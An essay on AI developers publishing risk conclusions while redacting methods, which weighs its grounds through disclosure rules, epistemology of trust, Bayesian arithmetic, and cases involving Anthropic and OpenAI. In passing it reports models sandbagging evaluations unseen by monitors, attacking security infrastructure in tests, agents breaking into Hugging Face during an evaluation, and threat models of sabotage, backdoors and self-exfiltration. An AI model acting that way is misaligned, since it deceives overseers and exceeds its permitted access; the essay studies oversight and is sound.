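# Disclosing AI risk conclusions without methods, and which moral grounds this satisfies

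## What a redacted AI risk report says and leaves out

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish reports on the dangers those systems could pose, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the organisation that runs them. In these reports, developers state their conclusions, for instance that a risk is "low" or that a model has not reached a capability level they defined in advance as dangerous. They often withhold part of the basis for these conclusions. The public version may leave out test questions, results, security arrangements and training details, sometimes because these could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

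A *redacted disclosure* is a published report that states a conclusion about risk but withholds some or all of the methods and evidence behind it. Outsiders who read one learn what the developer concluded about a danger that may affect them, but they may have little to check it with. Whether that is enough depends on why the developer owed them anything.

The main argument for withholding is that disclosure can create an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be hazardous too, because a capable person may only need to know that something is possible. Attention is also a hazard, because public discussion of the most harmful methods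 shortens an attacker's otherwise long search through the possibilities.

On this account, a developer's conclusion can itself be hazardous. If a developer announces that its model can now help with weapons, attackers learn which model to try. Even an honest notice of redaction carries some risk because, as Bostrom observed, an adversary who detects an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Both risks are probably much smaller than the risk of publishing a working protocol.

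### The layers of a report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It commits the company to publishing a new Risk Report every three to six months. Each report should cover the threat models (the specific ways an AI system might contribute to a catastrophe), the evaluations of each model and their results, the safeguards in place, the company's reasoning, and a conclusion for each threat and overall.

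A developer can publish some parts of a risk report and withhold others. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff write a set of tasks, and the model succeeds in 3 of 60 attempts, or 5%. They had decided in advance that a 10% success rate would cross the danger threshold. The developer publishes only "threshold not crossed, risk low" and withholds the test results, the 10% threshold and the content of the tasks.

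| Layer | What it contains | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The finding, such as a risk level or whether a model crossed a threshold | "Threshold not crossed, risk low" (published) |
| Stated uncertainty | How sure the developer is, and what could prove it wrong | None given |
| Reasoning | The argument from the evidence to the conclusion | 5% is below 10%, and a model below the threshold poses little risk (withheld) |
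| Evidence | Results and observations | 3 successes in 60 attempts (withheld) |
| Method | How the developer produced the evidence and turned it into a conclusion: test design, sample, decision rule | 60 attempts at a set of tasks, with a threshold of 10% (withheld) |
| Operational detail | Whatever in the method or results would help someone cause the harm | The content of the tasks (withheld) |
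| Notice of withholding | A statement that something is missing, perhaps with a reason | Depends on the rules the developer follows |

The published line contains two conclusions. "Threshold not crossed" is a comparison between two numbers, which anyone who had the numbers could repeat. "Risk low" is a judgment that depends on whether 10% was a sensible threshold and on what counted as a success. If a success meant correctly answering a textbook question about cell culture, 3 successes would be little cause for alarm, but if it meant producing a complete and workable plan for a weapon, a model that succeeded once in every twenty attempts would be frightening wherever the developer had set the threshold.

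The same line would have been accurate after 0 successes, after 5, or after 29 with a threshold of 50%. (How much 60 attempts can establish about the model's true success rate is a separate statistical question.) Of the items the developer withheld, only the content of the tasks resembles instructions for building a weapon, and the 10% figure would not help anyone build one.

### Redaction in practice

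Anthropic's reports are much longer than one line, but they contain the same layers. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives its conclusions in a summary table. The company rated the risk "very low but not negligible" both for sabotage by its models and for help with chemical and biological weapons of known types, and "very low" for automated research. The entry for novel chemical and biological weapons combines a conclusion with a stated uncertainty, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report sets out its reasoning on sabotage in numbered claims, one of which is that the model could not undermine the company's own assessment of its alignment, meaning whether the model has dangerous goals. In the table of contents, item 7.7 is titled only "Appendix redacted". It sits between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the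 learned numbers that make up a model), which begins on the same page. Readers can tell from the contents list that something was removed, but not what it was about.

The practice is older than that edition. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic explained that it had redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. It gave the same two reasons in its later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The amount of missing text can be modest. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, METR had access to five passages that were missing from the public version of one report, apparently the Opus 4.6 one. Readers can't tell from the count alone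 whether those passages were trivial or central to the argument.

A redacted report can still contain bad news. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, writes that Anthropic admitted what that headline describes in the August 2026 edition of its risk report. In the same edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer would reject) from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, read the August edition closely and credited the company with disclosing a good deal that it could have kept quiet, some of it alarming. He still found many of the later claims in the misalignment argument hard to evaluate as an outsider.

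His complaint is only partly about redaction. Even when a developer prints an argument in full, readers may be unable to test its premises, because the premises rest on experience that only the developer has. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI praises the Risk Reports for adding transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside commentary now includes notices about redaction too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, and that it had redacted nothing.

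### What the rules allow a developer to withhold

Anthropic's rules stand in section 3.5 of the policy, in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. The company undertakes to publish a public version of each Risk Report and to aim for as few redactions as possible. It then lists four reasons for which it may redact:

- to comply with legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties;
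- to protect intellectual property, including technical details of its models and training methods;
- to protect public safety, by holding back information that someone could exploit to cause harm;
- to protect the privacy of individuals.

The reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" these four. Anthropic also commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that in many cases the justification will be "very high-level". The duty to disclose redactions is new in version 3.4, although Anthropic notes in its changelog that its previous Risk Report already met it.

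In September 2025, California enacted a comparable rule in Senate Bill 53. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger developers releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

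AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, includes the full redaction clause. A developer may make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character and justification of the redaction in the published version, as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause does not name anyone who may read that information.

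On paper, the California statute restricts redactions more tightly than Anthropic's policy does. It allows them only when necessary and for a closed list of reasons, while Anthropic promises only to aim for few. But the policy calls for more detailed disclosure. The statute requires developers to publish summaries, and they must describe a redaction only if they remove something from a document. A developer can therefore write a thin summary without having to describe what it left out. Anthropic's policy calls for the evaluation results themselves unless the company finds a reason to remove them.

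Under the policy, the invented developer's report should include the 3 successes in 60 by default, with a notice if they are left out. Under the statute, the developer might be able to summarize the results as "threshold not crossed, risk low" without any notice. The statute's text doesn't make clear how little a summary can contain and still count as one.

Only some of the interests these rules protect concern public safety. In Anthropic's list, the public safety reason clearly does, and some of the legal duties may too, since export controls and national security rules exist partly to keep dangerous knowledge from hostile actors. Trade secrets, ordinary contracts and personal privacy are other interests. In the Californian list, cybersecurity could count as either a public safety interest or a commercial one. A description of how a developer guards its model weights would help a thief,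 who might then run the model without safeguards, but a company also has commercial reasons to prevent theft.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include the loss a firm suffers when a rival obtains its secrets, which he listed as an "intellectual property hazard". By that definition, a training recipe and a recipe for a virus are both hazardous, but the moral reasons for hiding them are very different. A developer that hides a training recipe is mostly protecting its own revenue rather than strangers, so the people who bear the risk have less reason to accept the gap in the evidence. The redaction notice for the Opus 4.6 report presents the two motives as alternatives, with "either" and "or", so readers cannot tell which one explains a particular gap.

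### Four grounds for disclosure, and a test

Both sets of rules focus on whether a developer had a good enough reason to remove a passage. A developer could meet that standard for every redaction and still publish a document that is useless to the people who needed it, because the standard doesn't cover what remains. Assessing the remaining text requires starting from the reasons for disclosing.

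There are four main moral grounds for disclosure, and on each the developer owes it to a different person or body. On the autonomy ground, people exposed to a risk should be able to make their own decisions in light of it. On the rescue ground, those who know of a grave danger should warn the endangered and help those who can protect them. On the democratic ground, citizens and their representatives should be able to judge and govern the risks that companies impose on the public. On the accountability ground, those who impose a risk should answer to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Lawmakers tend to invoke several grounds together. The legislature, for example, appealed to public trust, accountability and the protection of the public in the findings that open the Californian statute.

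A disclosure satisfies each of the four grounds when it gives the addressee what that person needs to act on the interest the ground protects. The document's length and general candour do not matter. Publication may not matter either, if the addressee is an official who could receive the information privately. The same report can therefore satisfy one ground but not another.

Anthropic's policy contains something close to this test for one kind of reader. The company calls a report "significantly redacted" when it omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall level of risk, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". For its most capable class of models, the company must then obtain an outside review. The definition is rightly based on what remains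 in the report and what a reader could do with it. But a safety researcher who wants to check an argument needs different information from a family deciding whether to worry, a health agency deciding what to stockpile, or a legislator deciding how to vote.

A developer can fail the test without acting wrongly. The omitted information may be operational detail that nobody should publish, in which case the danger of publishing it can outweigh the moral ground for disclosure. That ground is still unmet, and the developer may owe the people it would have informed something else instead.

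## How far a conclusion without evidence should be believed

A disclosure can help its recipients only if they have reason to believe it, whatever moral ground requires the developer to make it. A family cannot plan around a risk rating it has no reason to trust, and a legislator who relies on one when voting is guessing. Readers of a redacted disclosure have little more than the company's word.

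Most people hold most of their beliefs on someone else's word. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked when such a belief is rational, using as an example his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer, for which he had no evidence. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argued that B's belief in the claim is then rational too, even if B lacks the training to follow A's evidence. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what the society knew.

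B's reasons, though, support the belief that A knows the subject. They add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. Specialists are part of such chains too. Hardwig reproduced the first page of a physics paper with 99 authors and remarked that many contributors to such a paper would not know where a given number in it came from.

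Most readers would have to take even a full disclosure on trust, so a redacted one is not defective merely because it requires trust. Redaction mainly affects the people who could have checked the full version. Hardwig thought that a layperson should normally defer to an expert, unless there is reason to suspect that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He noted that these suspicions matter less among peers, who can test an argument on its merits and will catch a biased colleague. If a developer withholds its methods, outside specialists can't do this. A virologist who reads "threshold not crossed, risk low" is then almost in the position of a layperson, and the developer's motives matter to her as much as to anyone.

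### Which checks survive redaction

Hardwig described lay trust in experts as blind, but Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought it often need not be. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A reader of a risk report is usually worse placed than Goldman's novice, because she hears from one company about its own product and has no rival expert to consult who knows the model as well.

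Redaction damages the arguments most directly. Goldman allowed that a novice who cannot follow a debate between experts may still learn something from how it goes. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and the other can never answer, that is some sign of who knows more. But this works only if the critic has something specific to attack, and a critic who has not seen the test design can raise only general objections. The developer can answer those by pointing to material the critic is not allowed to see.

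When a developer withholds its methods, readers can still look up who works there and what they have published. These credentials show that the staff could run a good test, but not that they ran one.

When a report withholds its methods, other people's agreement with its conclusion often adds no evidence. Goldman showed that if X asserts a claim and Y then agrees, Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y would be more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. If the two chances are equal, Y is what Goldman called a "non-discriminating reflector" of X and adds nothing, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. Ten newspapers that repeat a risk rating from a press release therefore make it no more probable. A distinguished scientist's endorsement of a redacted report is evidence only to the extent that she could have caught errors from the public text. A reviewer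 with access to the withheld parts can add more, as METR could when it read passages missing from the public version of one of Anthropic's reports.

Interests are the easiest thing to check, since nobody needs secret material to know that a developer earns money when its model goes on sale. Goldman cited a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable conclusion should therefore be expected when a company sponsors the report, though the gap doesn't prove that the company reports were wrong, because companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

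Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, since a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. His example was a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which ordinary people will be able to confirm on the day. Track records work badly, however, for reassurances about rare disasters. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the true figure is 10%, there is still a 90% chance that a given year will pass without one. It would take about 22 years without a catastrophe to favour the 1% figure by 8 to 1, and by then the model would be long obsolete. A claim that a model can do something dangerous is easier to settle, because somebody will eventually see the model do it.

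Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more hopeful about ordinary readers. She proposed that they judge scientists by expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, which includes answering objections and opening one's work to scrutiny. They would then look for a consensus among the scientists who pass. She argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can do this for global warming. Global warming is a favourable case, because climate scientists have spent decades publishing data and criticising one another's results in public.

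Experts can't form a consensus about a redacted risk report's conclusion when they haven't seen the evidence, and Anderson advises suspending judgment until a consensus exists. Her test of responsibility doesn't clearly settle whether to trust the developer either. Under that test, refusing to share data for no good reason counts against a scientist. But a developer may have an excellent reason, and readers often can't tell, because a company protecting the public could publish the same sentence as one hiding a weak result.

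Some philosophers doubt that these checks work even when nothing is withheld. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, disputes that assessing experts reliably gives a novice a better justified judgment. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her work on trust that openness is not enough, and that communication should be assessable, meaning that the audience can judge whether the speaker is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. A developer that has to withhold its methods can help meet this standard by stating how sure it is, saying what would prove it wrong, and correcting its mistakes in public. OpenAI made a small correction of this kind on September 22, 2026, when it revised some health evaluation scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had misconfigured the original test.

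Developers usually want readers to accept a decision as well as believe a conclusion, since a risk report normally supports releasing a model or continuing to run it. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett distinguishes believing what experts say from following what they recommend, and argues that following them raises further difficulties for a novice. A reader could accept that a risk is "very low but not negligible" and still object to taking that risk, because the developer's staff have no special expertise in how much risk other people should accept.

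### What the word "low" is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much a conclusion stated without evidence should change a reader's belief. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that before any report appears, a reader thinks a model has a 10% chance of being high risk. When the risk is low, the developer says "low" 95% of the time. When the risk is high, the developer still says "low" 60% of the time, perhaps because its tests miss the danger or because its staff read borderline results generously.

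Now imagine 1,000 such models. Of these, 900 are low risk, and the developer calls about 855 of them "low". The other 100 are high risk, and the developer calls about 60 of those "low" too. About 60 of the 915 "low" reports are therefore false, so a reader who sees "low" should reduce her estimate of the chance of high risk from 10% to about 6.6%. The developer calls the remaining 85 models "high", and about 40 of them are high risk, so a reader who sees "high" should raise her estimate from 10% to about 47%.

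The same calculation is shorter in odds:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the statement if the risk is high, divided by the chance of hearing it if the risk is low. For "low" it is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, which is not far from 1, the value that would leave her opinion unchanged. For "high" it is 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8.

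Suppose next that a reviewer sees the methods and lets a false "low" through in only 10% of the high-risk cases, while approving every true "low". There are then 10 false reports of "low" and 855 true ones, so a reader who sees "low" should put the probability of high risk at about 1.2%. The developer could publish the same words in both cases.

| Speaker | Says "low" when risk is high | Says "high" when risk is low | Chance of high risk after "low" | Chance of high risk after "high" |
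|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 60% | 5% | 6.6% | 47% |
| Developer with a reviewer who sees the methods | 10% | 5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| Developer that gains from sounding dangerous | 60% | 30% | 8.7% | 13% |

An alarming conclusion can be credible without its methods, but a reassuring one deserves little belief. A developer that loses money and time when it reports a danger has little reason to invent one, so false alarms should be rare. By this reasoning, Anthropic's August 2026 estimate of misalignment risk, which it raised from "very low" to "low", deserves more belief than the earlier one did, although both rest on the company's word.

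Another reason, apart from motives, is that one success is enough to show that a model can do something, whereas repeated failures may only mean that the testers asked badly or that the model was holding back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI added that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a poor test score is less reassuring when a model can hide an ability, while a model cannot fake a working attack that it is unable to produce.

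A warning without evidence is still not decisive. The 47% is slightly less than an even chance, and it depends on the reader's initial estimate. Someone who had put the risk at 1% would raise that estimate to only about 7.5% on hearing "high".

### GPT-6 Astra and the suspicion that danger sells

The table's last row is there because a danger claim can also be an advertisement. A company that announces that its model is dangerously good at something is also telling customers and investors that the model is good at it. If such a company raised false alarms 30% of the time, a conclusion of "high" would move the reader's estimate from 10% to only about 13%.

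OpenAI made a claim of this kind in September 2026. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, ranks the capability level "Critical" above "High". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

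On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but published no results from them. On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model it had placed there, and this time it gave some evidence:

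- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities.
- Because of concerns about contamination (the model may have met the test material in training), OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities.
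- In expert-led tests against a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened an HTML file.
- In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system in that statement, describe the vulnerabilities, or give the number of attempts behind the expert-led results. It left further detail on its testing to the system card. The vulnerabilities are operational detail, at least until someone fixes them. The number of attempts is not operational detail, and it matters because a model that breaks a browser once in five tries is a greater threat than one that needs five thousand.

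The published evidence also falls short of the definition. One browser, one operating system and a set of V8 flaws are not obviously "many" critical systems, and readers can't tell how much the experts contributed to the expert-led tests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, telling reporters that Astra can do such work "without a person guiding each step", which sounds less demanding than "without human intervention". The Axios story isn't independent evidence of the capability, because the reporters got the claim from OpenAI. A reader can reasonably believe that Astra finds and exploits unknown flaws in some well-protected software, but be less sure that it meets the Critical threshold as written.

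OpenAI's conclusion seems unlikely to be only advertising. The company did have something to sell. In the same statement it called Astra a significant increase in capability over GPT-5.6 Sol, and it planned to offer the advanced cyber functions to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. But the perfect ExploitBench score would have brought publicity without the Critical label, which requires stronger safeguards under the framework, both during development and before release. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first restricted the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

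These costs were real but not enormous. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after the designation and less than four weeks after the first warning. Some of the delay also had another cause. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Restricted access can even make a product more desirable. So the false alarm rate for a claim like this one is probably above 5%, though it seems unlikely to reach 30% when the claim obliges the company to slow down.

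The details OpenAI gave also make its conclusion easier to believe. It wrote that it was disclosing the two zero-day vulnerabilities from the V8 test to the software's maintainers, who can say so if the flaws are not there. That gives people outside the company a piece of the evidence, and if the maintainers publish their fixes, any security researcher can examine it. OpenAI also committed in August to having government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. Their findings would be separate evidence, unlike the company's second statement in September, which confirmed its own suspicion from August.

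*Path to Astra* also concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, but readers have much less reason to take OpenAI's word for this than for the claim that Astra is dangerous. OpenAI supported its conclusion about the safeguards with figures. On its own set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but a company preparing a launch would hope to find them, and a model that behaves well only when tested could also have made no attacks. Eight days later OpenAI added to the system card's section on alignment that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability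 across settings".

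## What people need to know to decide for themselves about AI risk

On the autonomy ground, which concerns people's own decisions, a developer owes disclosure to everyone its models may harm. Most of these people want to know whether to take a job, buy a product, change a plan or worry, and will never want to read a test design. Redaction makes it harder for them to have good reason to believe the developer's conclusion, but if they do have good reason, it isn't obvious that they need anything else.

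### What doctors owe patients

The best argument that conclusions are enough comes from medicine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose standard textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was first published in 1979, hold that a person acts autonomously when she acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influences. She needs to understand the facts that matter to her choice, but her understanding doesn't have to be complete.

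Courts have ruled on which facts patients need to decide about treatment. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Jerry Canterbury had become partly paralysed at 19 after a back operation. His surgeon, William Spence, had not mentioned the risk of paralysis, which he put at about 1%. A federal appeals court in Washington held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding whether to go ahead. The doctor must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, but does not have to give the patient "a short medical education".

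The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, because the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small and because the obstetrician believed that women who heard about such risks would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders got stuck, and the baby was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that the obstetrician should have told Montgomery about the risk. It added that a doctor must disclose a risk that the particular patient would care about, even if most patients would not, and that overwhelming a patient with technical detail does not meet the duty.

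Neither court suggested that the patient needed to see the studies behind the percentages. A volunteer in a drug trial has to learn more about the method, since researchers will carry it out on her, but even she can agree to take part without being told whether she is getting the drug. If people can make decisions about spinal surgery and childbirth without seeing the underlying data, they can presumably use a report on AI risk in the same way.

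The cases support a narrower claim, however. Both doctors had formed a conclusion about the overall danger, and the courts did not treat it as a substitute for disclosing the risk itself. When Canterbury's mother asked Spence whether the operation was serious, he told her that it was no more serious than any other. He gave no evidence for this conclusion, and it was useless to her because he had already judged whether the risk was acceptable, which was the patient's decision to make. The figure he left out, "about 1%", is also a conclusion, but it lets the patient make that decision. A developer's rating of "low" is more like Spence's answer than like that figure.

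### A chemical with a secret name

A US workplace rule comes closer to redacted disclosure, because it allows a company to keep a fact from the people who are exposed to its product. Under the Hazard Communication Standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, a manufacturer must supply a safety data sheet with each hazardous chemical. Paragraph (i) of the standard, 29 CFR 1910.1200, covers trade secrets and works as follows:

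1. The manufacturer may leave the chemical's specific identity off the sheet if it can support its claim that the identity is a trade secret. It may also withhold the exact concentration, but since an amendment in 2024 it has had to give a range from a fixed list, such as 1% to 5%.
2. It must state on the sheet that it is withholding the information as a trade secret, and must still describe the chemical's properties and effects.
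3. If a treating clinician decides that there is a medical emergency and that she needs the identity to treat the patient, the manufacturer must give it to her immediately. It can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement afterwards.
4. When there is no emergency, a health professional, an exposed worker or the worker's representative can request the identity in writing. The request has to describe a health need, such as choosing protective equipment, and explain why other information would not do. The person must also agree to keep the secret.
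5. A manufacturer that refuses must reply in writing within 30 days, give evidence that the identity is a trade secret, and explain how other information could meet the need. The requester can refer the refusal to OSHA, which can issue a citation if it finds the refusal unjustified.

A worker who cleans machine parts with a solvent can protect herself without knowing its name if the safety sheet states that the vapour is toxic and lists the respirator she should wear. Her doctor may need the name after an accident, and can then get it by phone.

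The rule seems to show that people can manage with conclusions as long as someone can get the rest when it matters. But the conclusions on a safety data sheet are unusually useful. Each hazard category is defined, often numerically. For example, a chemical is in category 2 for acute oral toxicity if the dose that kills half the test animals is above 5 and at most 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The sheet also includes instructions for the worker.

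Even so, OSHA at first underestimated what workers needed. Its original 1983 rule gave only health professionals access to the identities of trade-secret chemicals. A federal appeals court rejected that restriction in *United Steelworkers v. Auchter* (1985). A worker may want to look up the research on a substance herself, or ask her union to. The redaction clause in California's AI statute has an equivalent of the second step but not the third or fourth.

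The analogy is also imperfect because a clinician who leaks a solvent's name costs the manufacturer money, while someone who leaks the content of a bioweapons test may cause deaths. That is a good reason to restrict who gets the operational detail of an AI evaluation, but it does not explain why the published conclusion should be vaguer than the hazard warning on a drum of solvent.

### From "very low" to "low"

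A risk level is precise enough for a decision if every probability it covers would lead to the same choice. Suppose someone saving for retirement in 30 years wonders whether an AI catastrophe will make her savings pointless. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, she has a 99.7% chance of reaching retirement without one. At 1 in 1,000 that falls to 97%, and at 1 in 100 to 74%. She would probably save the same amount in the first two cases and might save less in the third, so a risk level that covered all three wouldn't help her decide how much to save, while one that covered only the first two would.

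Anthropic's recent ratings show how little a label can convey. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (the report a developer publishes alongside a new model) assessed overall alignment risk as "very low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A customer who compared the two summaries could easily conclude that the newer model was more dangerous.

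Anthropic's other statements don't support that reading. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests conduct in thousands of simulated scenarios. The rating had also changed before Opus 5.5 appeared, in the August Risk Report, and Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card only that the risk "remains" low.

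The fullest explanation of the change is in a third document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The company wrote that it raised the rating to reflect "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It did so even though it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation".

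The August report, which covers Anthropic's models and actions as of July 15, rated the risk "low". The Opus 5 card had rated it "very low" on July 24, nine days after that cutoff. The August report also covered an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. But Anthropic attributed the higher rating to the incidents and not to Model 2, so the change was mostly in the company's confidence in its own assessment.

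News coverage gave different accounts of the change. Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), presents it as a rise in risk. Constantin wrote that the company had raised its estimate to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence. That seems too simple, because a disclosure that models misbehaved during tests is itself evidence about the models. For someone who has to act on the estimate, more uncertainty about a catastrophe also usually means a higher chance of the bad outcome.

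Still, what a sensible person does about a changed rating depends on the cause, which the rating alone doesn't show. If it rose to "low" because investigators hadn't finished their work, she might wait for their findings, but if it rose to "low" because a new model behaved worse than the old one, she might avoid the new model.

Anthropic had also kept the same label when, by its own account, the risk rose. In its April risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, it judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, it again found the alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. These comparisons with earlier models were more informative than the rating. In August the label went up, although the arguments probably still supported the old one.

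On June 25, Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had listed alignment risk as "low" when the body of the document had "very low". The difference probably would not have changed the plans of anyone outside the company.

Neither the Opus 5 card nor the Mythos 5.1 card gives a probability for either label in its section on alignment risk. In July Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" substantially enabled by its models' misaligned actions, but in September it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm" caused by misalignment. A reader can't be sure that the two ratings measure the same thing. Both ratings cover the company's models taken together, so neither can help a customer choose between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

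A developer that has no trustworthy probability of misalignment to give could still publish a range as wide as its uncertainty. A reader could then at least see whether the point at which she would change her mind falls inside that range, and publishing it would not help anyone cause harm. The developer could object, with some reason, that a number would look more scientific than it is. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument of the August report as a sum of several risks, each a product of factors that Anthropic rates in words such as "low" or "somewhat low". The post calls many of the supporting arguments "hand-wavy", and multiplying such guesses would not produce a precise answer.

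### Deciding without a way out

Information was valuable to Montgomery because she could have used it to choose a caesarean. The worker who handles the solvent can wear a respirator or, at some sacrifice, leave the job. Individuals have no similar way to avoid a global catastrophe. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic described the danger as actions by a misaligned system that would "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". People who have never used Claude would be as exposed to this danger as Anthropic's biggest customers.

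A developer that has informed the public about AI risks can't claim that the public consented to them. A patient who hears the risks of a treatment and goes ahead has accepted them, because she could have refused. A citizen who reads a risk report has no way to refuse the risks, so carrying on with her day doesn't mean she accepted them.

People can still have a strong interest in knowing about a danger they can't escape. When a direct genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, became available in 1993, doctors could not prevent the illness. Most people with an affected parent have chosen not to take the test, but some took it and used the result to decide about children, careers and money. They did not need the laboratory's protocol, because the result had an agreed meaning. A person with 40 or more repeats of a certain stretch of DNA will develop the disease if she lives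 a normal lifespan, while a person with 36 to 39 may or may not.

How useful an AI developer's conclusion is for such decisions depends on the kind of harm. Someone worried about an engineered pandemic can store masks and food, but a household can do much less about the dangers in the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* lists eight of them, including a model that sabotages safety research, one that hides a backdoor in code for a later model to use, and one that copies itself out of the company's control. Buying supplies doesn't protect against these, so a person making plans needs to know which danger a rating is about before she can use its size.

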